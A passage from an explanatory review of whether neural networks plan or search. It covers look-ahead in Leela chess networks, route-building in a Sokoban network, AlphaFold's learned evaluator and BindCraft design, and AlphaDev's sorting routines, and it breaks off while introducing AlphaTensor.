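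Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to later moves and alternative lines. Patching showed that the destination of the fifth move also mattered in most types of puzzle. Probes could still detect the seventh move, the player's own fourth, though with low accuracy. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network weighs the later consequences of both moves, which is closer to search.

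The connection that Jenner and colleagues found mattered a lot when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if checkmate followed, and much less otherwise. But it worked similarly whether the capture came early or late in the line, so it is more general than a store of memorised positions. Patching the opponent's moves had little effect on its own, although a player who plans properly has to allow for those moves. Cruz concludes that these tests cannot settle whether the network truly plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way.

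### When caution overrides look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many cases where the same Leela network looked ahead correctly but still played the wrong move. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and read out the move the network would then play. Its rating was 609 after the first layer and 1117 after the twelfth, then rose steeply to 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 with all fifteen.

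In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. The correct line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

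They repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Probes could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output also gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training on ordinary games, where sacrifices are usually bad, had taught the network to avoid them even when they win. To test this, they took scores for king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish and measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that improved these scores. Late layers put more weight on safety. The researchers then shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten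 puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly lost.

The experiment shows that caution contributes to these failures, but the 71.7% probably overstates how often caution suppresses a finished calculation. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so a less cautious network should do better even on puzzles that no layer had solved before, and the same shift did solve 34.4% of those. Some middle layers may also have found the right move partly because they favour checks and captures. In forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move led just before the last layer, the researchers also cut the connection that carries information from the third move back to the first. The correct move lost its lead in only 29.9% of these puzzles, so other connections or simpler rules must often have supported it too.

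These findings show that a network can compute a good line without playing it. The study also confirms look-ahead in more positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. The full engine also solved them, given enough search. By checking where moves lead, explicit search can thus correct a bias toward a wrong move that the network would follow when playing alone.

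### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Chess networks are hard to analyse, so some of the clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers at DeepMind designed a network for such puzzles that learned by trial and error, without a simulator or a search procedure. Its memory is a grid that matches the board and persists between steps, so unlike Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, it can keep a plan from one step to the next.

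In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes on the network to predict, for each square, which way the player would enter it and which way a box would leave it. The predictions joined up into routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When they made the player wait for five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

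Bush and colleagues then altered the plans in 200 levels where the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added numbers to the network's memory that marked the short path as unused and pointed the player towards the long one. The player took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. A similar change to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of the same size worked in only about 30% of cases for the player and between 4% and 32% for the box.

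In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and found longer plans. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network also sometimes walked in circles before making a move it could not undo, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. But the researchers found no place where the network assigned values to competing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that it refined one plan rather than searching among several.

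A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network builds a route. The network has several grids of numbers for each direction. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means a box on that square will go right.

1. It marks possible first steps beside the boxes and possible last steps beside the targets.
2. It extends these marks a square at a time from both ends, and turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.
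3. It puts negative numbers at walls and other obstacles. These spread back along the route and erase the part that leads to a dead end.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

The researchers tested these steps by interfering with them. Erasing the stored values in the 59 grids that hold routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 grids cut it by 10.5%. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

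This partly answers the doubt from 2024, because the network holds rival routes and chooses between them. Its method of choosing is crude, because the grids do not record how long a route is, even though training rewarded short solutions. The network tends to choose short routes because they join up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. This still counts as planning in the sense used so far, since the network builds sequences of actions and uses learned rules about where each push leads. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned in training to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning.

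The mechanism also shows how learned planning can be both real and narrow. The network trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a forty-by-forty level when the researchers multiplied its route-extending weights by 1.4. However, those weights encode how a pushed box moves in Sokoban, so the simulator is built into the planner, and a puzzle with different rules would need different weights.

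### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Recognising patterns and planning also overlap, because a player can recognise that a position calls for a certain plan. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the patterns AlphaZero's network learned during training include many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game.

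In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They used both its network and its search tree to find patterns of activation that went with particular sequences of moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI system could learn from it to choose better moves. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated each remaining concept, along with AlphaZero's moves.

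The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives an example of such a concept. White is attacking on the kingside, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

After studying the examples, all four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. With so few players, some of the gain may have come from practice or from getting better at guessing what an engine would play. AlphaZero's search examines far more positions than a person can, so the grandmasters could not have copied it. But they could learn which plans to consider, and that part of AlphaZero's skill was evidently simple enough for a person to use.

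## Does AlphaFold search?

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. It has no opponent and chooses no actions, so if it reaches its accuracy without searching, superhuman performance in a narrow domain is not by itself a sign of strong planning. But the Sokoban network learned to build plans although nobody had programmed a search into it. AlphaFold also improves its answer in many small steps, and some evidence suggests that those steps work like a search for a better shape.

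### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Determining one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, but reading the order of its amino acids (its sequence) is quick. The folding problem is to predict the shape from the sequence.

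Finding a protein's most stable shape, the one with the lowest energy, by trying every possible shape would take far too long. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids can take about 10^300 shapes, yet real proteins fold within seconds, which leaves them time to try about 10^8 at most. Karplus (1997) considers a chain of 100 amino acids with 10^70 shapes. Trying them all, at one every 10^−11 seconds, would take about 10^52 years. Levinthal concluded that proteins do not sample shapes blindly. He thought that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest of the folding.

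Before AlphaFold, programs such as Rosetta looked for stable shapes with a handmade energy function, a formula that estimates how stable each shape is. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, describe two obstacles, both of which chess programmers also faced. It is hard to write an energy function that is both accurate and quick to compute, and even a perfect one would leave an astronomical number of shapes to search.

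### From a sequence to a shape

DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold in a prediction contest in 2018, then replaced it with a completely different network, AlphaFold 2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 works.

1. Related sequences: standard programs look through databases of billions of sequences for proteins that share an ancestor with the target, and line them up. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a matching mutation in the other. Positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close to each other. AlphaFold can also use the known shapes of up to four related proteins as templates.
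2. Evoformer: this part of the network has 48 blocks of layers and works on two tables. One holds the lined-up sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target. Each block passes information between the tables. It also makes the pairs consistent with one another, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.
3. Structure module: the network now treats each amino acid as a separate piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them over several rounds. It may temporarily pull neighbours in the chain apart, which lets it adjust every part of the protein at once.
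4. Recycling: AlphaFold feeds its results back in as extra inputs and runs the same network again, for four passes in all. This makes the prediction considerably more accurate.
5. Clean-up: a conventional physics program removes small impossibilities, such as overlapping atoms. This step barely moves the atoms and does not improve the measured accuracy.

The database look-up in step 1 collects evidence but does not score candidate shapes, so it is not search in the sense used so far. Along with the coordinates, AlphaFold outputs a confidence score for each amino acid, which estimates how accurate that part of the prediction is. The network takes about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 amino acids.

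AlphaZero's network learned from the results of its own searches, but AlphaFold's learned mainly from experimentally determined protein shapes in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Training reduced the distance between predicted and measured atom positions. Jumper and colleagues then used the trained network to predict shapes for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on these together with the real data. This improved accuracy considerably, although no search had produced the extra examples.

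### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 2 predicts only the structures of proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to combinations of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. This single model was substantially more accurate than strong specialised programs in all but one of the categories tested.

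AlphaFold 3 keeps the table of pairs but uses much less computation on the related sequences. It also replaces the structure module with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In training, the researchers added random noise to the true atom positions, and the network learned to recover the originals. The network has to learn local details, such as the angles between bonds, when there is little noise, and the overall arrangement when there is a lot. To make a prediction, AlphaFold 3 starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

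Different random starts can lead to different shapes, so the program usually generates 25 candidates. It ranks them by the network's confidence, with penalties for some physical impossibilities. This is an explicit search, and how much it helps depends on the problem. For antibodies attached to their targets, the top-ranked predictions kept improving as Abramson and colleagues increased the number of random seeds from 5 to 1,000. They found no such large gain for other kinds of molecule.

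### The CASP14 results

The standard test in this field is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which takes place every two years. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found or are about to find but have not yet published. Competitors submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental shapes.

The main accuracy measure is GDT_TS. According to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, it is the average of the percentages of atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, counting one carbon atom from each amino acid. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) If 70% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, and all within 4, the score is (70 + 90 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 90. Kryshtafovych,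 Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, explain that a score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. They treat anything above 90 as competitive with experiment, because experimental shapes contain errors too.

At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Its lead over the other entrants was large on every measure.

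| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in the protein's backbone | 0.96 ångströms | 2.8 ångströms |
| Average TM-score | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Total in the official ranking | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| GDT_TS on the hardest targets | Usually above 80 | Below 60 |

*Protein Structure Prediction* reports the leading entrants' TM-scores, which also measure how well two shapes match, with 1 being a perfect match. The totals come from Prediction Center's *14th Community Wide Experiment*, which adds up how many standard deviations each group was above the average on each target. AlphaFold was 2.65 standard deviations above average per target, and the runner-up, David Baker's group, was 0.99. The figures for the hardest targets are from *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, which also reports an assessor's remark that the then anonymous group was close to solving the folding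 problem "or they cheated somehow". Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted only four of the 96 targets on which any other group scored higher than AlphaFold.

### Prediction or search?

AlphaFold does not plan, because nothing in its output corresponds to an action. A protein has the same shape whatever AlphaFold predicts. If picking one shape out of 10^300 counted as optimization, it would amount to about 1,000 bits of optimization power, but this figure measures how much the prediction narrows the possibilities and gives no evidence of how the network arrived at it.

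At CASP14, AlphaFold used a small explicit search around its network. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team made five predictions for each target, using five trained versions of the network, and ranked them by confidence. The top-ranked predictions had an average GDT_TS of 88.01, compared with an average of 87.32 across all five. Choosing among candidates therefore added 0.69 points on a 100-point scale, and AlphaFold would have won easily without this step. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero without its search was weaker than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol.

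The researchers searched harder when a prediction looked doubtful. One such case was ORF8, a protein from the Covid-19 virus, for which their first look-up found only 19 aligned sequences. They tried several sets of related sequences and kept the one that gave the highest confidence. They also built an experimental version of AlphaFold that gave more varied predictions, ran it five more times to get 20 more predictions, and put the two most confident at the top of their submission. In this search, people decided what to try and used AlphaFold's confidence to evaluate the results.

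It is harder to tell whether the network's layers carry out a search of their own. In the first of the two papers, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 Evoformer blocks, to show what shape the network would produce at that point. Four passes through the blocks gave 192 intermediate shapes for each protein. For an easy protein, the network had the final shape within the first few layers, which looks more like recognition than search. For ORF8, it rearranged large parts of the protein through many layers before it settled on a good shape, and Jumper and colleagues write that the network "searches". That word may be too strong, because the intermediate shapes show one guess changing, but not that the network scored the guess or compared it with others.

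### A learned energy function

More specifically, Roney and Ovchinnikov suggested that AlphaFold had learned an approximate energy function, which scores how well a shape suits a sequence. They use "energy" loosely, for any function that is lowest near the true shape. On this account, the network uses the related sequences to get close to the right shape, and its later layers then adjust the shape step by step towards a nearby minimum. They call those layers an "unrolled optimizer", meaning that successive layers act as successive steps of an optimization program.

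If this is right, AlphaFold should be able to recognise a good shape even without the information it needs to find one. To test this, Roney and Ovchinnikov took 133 proteins with known shapes and, for each, thousands of decoys, which are candidate shapes that may be nearly right or badly wrong. They gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, but no related sequences. They also removed the decoy's amino acid sequence and most of its side chains, because AlphaFold was overconfident when the template's sequence closely matched the target's.

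They scored each decoy by multiplying together two of AlphaFold's confidence measures and the similarity between the decoy and the shape AlphaFold produced. The similarity was necessary because AlphaFold's confidence applies to its own output, which may differ from the decoy. They then compared the ranking of decoys by this score with the ranking by true accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

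| Method | Average rank correlation with true accuracy | Average TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built to judge protein models | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta's energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Without related sequences or a template, AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408. It could therefore judge candidate shapes very well even when it could not find the right one itself. Some of the proteins may have been in AlphaFold's training data, so Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on newer ones from CASP14, using the 150 best predictions that automatic servers had submitted for each target. AlphaFold chose among these better than any method that had competed at judging accuracy.

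This is good evidence that AlphaFold contains a learned evaluator. The evidence that its layers use the evaluator to improve a shape is less direct, because the test measured the quality of the scores, not the steps between layers. A network could learn to recognise accurate shapes without using its scores to improve a shape.

Roney and Ovchinnikov's next experiment suggests that any search inside the network is limited. They joined two copies of AlphaFold, so that the first produced a shape from an arbitrary sequence and the second scored how well that shape suited the target protein. They repeatedly adjusted the arbitrary sequence to raise the score. Without related sequences, this wider search clearly improved the prediction for 50 of 123 proteins over a single copy of AlphaFold with three rounds of recycling. The search sometimes got stuck on a wrong shape that no small change would improve.

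A later study, *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, tested whether AlphaFold could predict which proteins attach to LC8, a small protein with many partners. AlphaFold's scores correlated with binding strengths measured in the laboratory. The study supports the idea that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but according to the study, this function is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near minima. AlphaFold may therefore score nearly finished shapes accurately without containing a realistic model of how a protein folds.

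AlphaFold seems to combine a strong evaluator with at most a short-range search, and it depends on related sequences to get close to the answer. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would plan.

### Designing proteins with AlphaFold

In protein design, people choose a shape or function and look for a sequence that produces it. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences. AlphaFold can act as the simulator, by predicting a sequence's shape, and as the evaluator, by estimating how reliable that prediction is. When another program searches for sequences that score well, AlphaFold becomes part of an optimizer, even though its network is unchanged.

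Many designers want binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for example to block a protein involved in a disease. BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, designs binders with AlphaFold 2. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* and *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describe the procedure.

1. The user chooses a target protein, a range of lengths for the binder and, if they wish, the site where it should attach. BindCraft starts with a random sequence.
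2. A version of AlphaFold 2 trained on groups of proteins predicts how the binder and the target would fit together. BindCraft scores the result by AlphaFold's confidence, the number of contacts between the two proteins, and other desired properties.
3. BindCraft works backwards through the network to calculate which changes to the sequence would raise the score. It makes those changes and repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.
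4. Another network, from the ProteinMPNN family, redesigns the parts of the binder that do not touch the target, so that the protein is easier to produce and dissolves better.
5. A version of AlphaFold 2 trained only on single proteins predicts the combined shape again. BindCraft discards designs with low confidence, too few contacts, or a predicted position too far from the original one.

The calculation in step 3 makes the search practical because a single backward pass estimates the effect of every possible change at once, whereas trying random changes would mean running AlphaFold once for each. BindCraft is still searching rather than planning, because the order in which it changes the amino acids has no effect on the finished protein.

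BindCraft's reported laboratory success rates range from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. Success rates in earlier work were generally below 1% or even below 0.01%, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Targets and definitions of success differ between studies, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but designers now need to make and test far fewer proteins to find one that works. Part of the gain came from better evaluation alone. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports that using AlphaFold 2 or a similar network, RoseTTAFold, to select promising binders from those designed by older methods raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

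Optimizing against a predictor will favour any sequence that the predictor overrates. Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara (2025) note in *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* that AlphaFold sometimes gives high confidence to badly modelled regions. BindCraft's second check should catch some of these mistakes, but both checks use versions of AlphaFold 2 and may miss the same errors. According to *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, methods like BindCraft have so far outperformed networks that generate binders directly, and one proposed reason is that their designs have already been optimized for the score used to filter them. Laboratory tests are therefore much better evidence than computed scores.

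The goal in this process comes from outside AlphaFold, usually from a person. In *ProteinMCP*, an AI agent ran BindCraft and produced six candidate binders for PD-L1, a target of cancer drugs. AlphaFold makes the same kind of prediction for any sequence it receives, whether the designer wants a medicine or a toxin.

### AlphaFold's successors and the unsolved problems

In May 2026, the Biohub, a research institute, released ESMFold2, one of several systems that now compete with AlphaFold 3. It builds on a protein language model, a network that learns patterns from billions of protein sequences much as a chatbot's network learns from text. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that its developers used it to predict 1.1 billion structures, over 800 million more than are in AlphaFold's public database. The developers found it better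 than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins fit together, including antibodies and their targets. They also used it to design antibodies and other binders, a high proportion of which worked in the laboratory. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist, wondered how well it handles proteins very unlike known ones, a weakness of the first ESMFold.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a proprietary drug design engine in February 2026. The company reports that the engine is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a test of how small molecules attach to proteins, those least like the training data. It also reports that the engine makes highly accurate predictions for antibodies 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3, and that it outperforms the best physics-based methods at predicting how strongly small molecules bind.

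In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the team, with some members leaving and others moving to Isomorphic or to other projects at Google. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was going to Anthropic. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. The break-up did not surprise him, but he pointed to changing shapes and binding as open problems.

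The following CASP results support both of Moult's judgements. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, review CASP16, which took place in 2024, before ESMFold2 and Isomorphic's engine. For most single proteins, predictions were about as close to the experimental shapes as experimental error allows. Results were much worse elsewhere:

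- Changing shapes: the assessors counted partial successes on five of ten targets that take several distinct shapes. Only one of the five included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.
- RNA: nearly all predictions were poor when no similar structure was known, and deep learning did no better than older methods. The likely reason is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures.
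- Binding strength: the best ranking of small molecules by how strongly they bind had a Kendall correlation of 0.42 with the true order. This means that it put about 71% of pairs in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. Giving competitors the experimental shapes did not help.

AlphaFold 3 also makes predictions that are physically wrong. In a test on small molecules attached to proteins, 4.4% of its predictions contained a part that was the mirror image of the correct one. It sometimes places atoms, or even whole chains, on top of one another. It can predict an ordered structure for a region that has no fixed shape, though usually with very low confidence. Abramson and colleagues also describe cereblon, a protein that is open on its own and closes when certain drugs attach to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, including in all ten samples of the protein on its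 own.

More search does not reliably fix such errors. At CASP16, the MassiveFold group gave the other competitors about 8,040 candidate shapes for many of the targets. These helped some weaker groups but generally did not improve the best results. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores were good at picking out accurate single-protein structures from this collection, so the evaluator was not always the problem. A search can only choose among the candidates it generates, and in the cereblon example the correct open shape never appeared. The best group on antibodies did better by using a physics-based program to generate different starting positions for AlphaFold to refine, but it still scored poorly on three of the eight targets.

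## Can the same search method be moved to a new domain?

Anyone who moves a search method to a new domain has to redefine the options it can generate and how it scores them. AlphaZero's method needed little adjustment to move between board games. In 2023, DeepMind used it in AlphaDev, which writes short programs for sorting lists of numbers, a task that doesn't look like a game.

### Sorting as a one-player game

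Sorting programs usually split a long list into shorter and shorter pieces and use a small routine to sort the last few items in each piece. Computers run these routines trillions of times a day, so even a tiny saving is useful. Programmers had already spent decades refining them.

Most programmers write in languages such as C++, and a compiler translates their code into assembly instructions, the basic steps that a processor carries out. One instruction copies a number from memory into a register, which is one of the processor's few very fast storage slots. Another compares two numbers. A third copies a number only if the last comparison came out a certain way. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned the writing of such code into a game for one player:

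- Situation: the program written so far, and the contents of the registers and memory after it runs on a set of test lists.
- Moves: adding one instruction to the end of the program.
- Reward: points for correctness, based on how the program's output compares with the sorted lists, and for speed, based on either the number of instructions or the measured running time.
- End: the game stops after a limited number of moves. AlphaDev wins if the program is correct and fast.

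The simulator is exact, because running the program shows what each instruction does. AlphaDev chooses instructions by Monte Carlo tree search, much as AlphaZero chooses moves. Mankowitz and colleagues kept most of AlphaZero's settings but designed a new network. One part, a transformer like those in language models, processes the instructions, and another part processes the registers and memory. They also removed many pointless or illegal moves, such as making two comparisons in a row or reading the same memory location twice.

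AlphaDev's network has two value outputs, one for correctness and one for speed. Timing a program reliably takes thousands of measurements, so AlphaDev used the network's speed estimate during the search, and the researchers had to time less than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Training started from scratch and took at most two days, with up to 512 of Google's chips playing the games.

Short sorting routines are also unusually easy to check. Three numbers can come in only 13 different orders, counting ties. The programs only compare and copy, so one that sorts all 13 patterns will sort any three numbers. The number of patterns grows quickly, to 4,683 for six numbers and 47,293 for seven. A long-known shortcut for simpler sorting methods is to test only lists of zeros and ones, but it can fail for assembly code. Mankowitz and colleagues give a program of 26 instructions that sorts every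 list of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They proved that the shortcut works if the program uses conditional copies only in certain ways, and restricted AlphaDev's moves to match. With this test and a few other changes, a variant of AlphaDev saved three instructions on lists of six, two on lists of seven and one on lists of eight.

### How AlphaDev saved an instruction

In the main results below, the first three routines sort lists of one fixed length, and the others sort lists of any length up to a maximum.

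| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Three items | 17 | 18 |
| Four items | 28 | 28 |
| Five items | 42 | 46 |
| Up to three items | 21 | 33 |
| Up to four items | 37 | 66 |
| Up to five items | 63 | 115 |

The saving on three items is small enough to follow by hand. Justine (2023) works through the code in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*. The routine sorts three numbers, A, B and C, in three steps.

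1. Compare B and C. Call the smaller one L and the larger one H.
2. Compare A and H. The larger one is the largest of all three numbers. Call the other one M.
3. Compare M and L. The smaller one comes first in the sorted list, and the larger one comes second.

Each step normally takes four instructions: one copies a number to a spare register so that it isn't lost, one compares, and two move the numbers if necessary. Three steps therefore take 12 instructions. Three more load the numbers from memory and three store the results, for a total of 18.

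AlphaDev leaves out the copy in step 3. The usual version copies M into the register for the smallest number, then replaces it with L if L is no larger than M. Without the copy, that register still contains A. If L is no larger than M, L replaces A and the result is the same. If M is smaller than L, M can't be H, because H is at least as large as L. M must therefore be A, which is already in the right register. With the numbers 1, 3 and 2, for example, L is 2, H is 3, and M is 1, which is A.

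In the longer routines, AlphaDev found a different overall plan. The human version for up to four items checks the length of the list and then runs a separate routine for two, three or four items. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three items and, if there is a fourth, puts it in place with a simplified routine. This approach needs far fewer instructions, but instruction counts don't predict speed well in programs with branches, where the processor may follow different paths. Among correct programs for up to five items, the longer ones tended to be faster. When AlphaDev optimized measured time instead of instruction count, its routines took about 4% to 6% less time than the human ones.

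### How much faster were the new routines?

Mankowitz and colleagues translated the routines for sorting three, four and five items into C++ and submitted them to libc++, a standard C++ library with millions of users. The maintainers accepted them, making the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. The new code cut sorting time by up to 70% for five items and by about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items.

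Most of the 70% figure can't come from AlphaDev's discoveries, because it compares the new code with an outdated baseline. The library's old code contained branches, which slow a processor down when it predicts the wrong path. The new code replaced them with conditional copies, a technique that the best human routines already used. AlphaDev saved no instructions in the routine for four items, yet the new library version took 57% to 75% less time than the old one. On long lists, the effect was small and sometimes negative, with the new code up to 2% slower for some lists of decimal numbers on one Intel processor.

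Justine wrote a simple sorting program that ran slower with the new routines, handling 255 megabytes a second compared with 275 without them. This suggests that the gain depends on the surrounding code, though a test of one program on one computer doesn't contradict the library's measurements. A different sorting library from Google, which processes several numbers with each instruction, reached 1,155 megabytes a second on the same machine.

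*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents two programs that sort three items in fewer than 17 instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues had written that an exhaustive search, covering roughly 10^32 programs, proved this was impossible. One of Neri's programs has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15, has no branches, and looks up the right order in a small table. Both rely on moves that AlphaDev's designers had left out of its game, so better search would not have found them. Seventeen may be the minimum within the game, but it isn't the minimum for the processor. In Neri's tests, AlphaDev's version also took 6% to 29% longer than a plain C++ version, even though compilers turn the C++ version into 18 instructions.

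Soon after the paper appeared, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported that GPT-4, a general language model, had suggested deleting the same instruction when he gave it the existing code. This weakens the claim that simpler methods could not have found the saving. But GPT-4 started with a nearly finished program, and AlphaDev with an empty one. The comparison also covered only one short routine, and did not test whether GPT-4 could write the longer routines or find savings at a reasonable rate without also suggesting deletions that break the program.

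Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a search that makes random edits to a program, and found that the starting point matters a lot. Starting from nothing, the random search did not find the best routine for three, four or five items. When it started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three and needed less computation. AlphaDev did better on the routines with branches, even when the random search began with a good program. AlphaDev also examined far fewer programs, at most 12 million compared with up to 31 trillion.

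### A specialised search does it on a notebook

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, found the short sorting routines about 100 times faster than AlphaDev, on an ordinary notebook computer and without any learning. They used A* search, a classical method that first extends the partial programs that seem closest to a solution. For three items, they could list all the shortest programs and time each one. For four, they proved that the shortest program has 20 instructions, plus eight that load and store the numbers. AlphaDev's program also has 28 in total, so no program using the same kinds of instruction can be shorter.

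Their search is fast because they designed it around sorting. To judge a partial program, for example, they run it on every possible order of the numbers and count how many different orders remain. Three numbers have six possible orders, and a finished program leaves only one. They also discard partial programs that have lost one of the numbers, and programs that behave exactly like one already found.

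This is some evidence against the view that a general method makes specialised knowledge unnecessary. Hanson's side of the argument with Yudkowsky suggests that a search built for sorting should do better at sorting, and here it did, by a wide margin. Ullrich and Hack had the advantage of knowing what AlphaDev had found, but their program also proved results that AlphaDev could not. The general method is most useful when nobody has worked out what a good partial solution looks like. Counting the remaining orders helps only with sorting, while AlphaDev's designers could train the same kind of system for other tasks by changing the tests and the reward.

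The researchers also applied AlphaDev to VarInt, a routine that decodes numbers in a format Google uses to store and send data. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the human one. The evidence that it is correct is weaker than for sorting, because the researchers rewarded AlphaDev for getting 80 common inputs right. For a programming contest problem, AlphaDev replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions, which made its program more than twice as long as a human solution but cut the running time by 12%. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, report that it also made part of a widely used hashing function (which turns data into short codes for quick look-up) 30% faster. They acknowledge that writing assembly code gets harder for AlphaDev as programs grow.

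### AlphaTensor, MuZero and AlphaProof

DeepMind had already used the method on an older mathematical problem, how to multiply matrices with fewer steps. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, especially in AI. The ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, plus some extra additions. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

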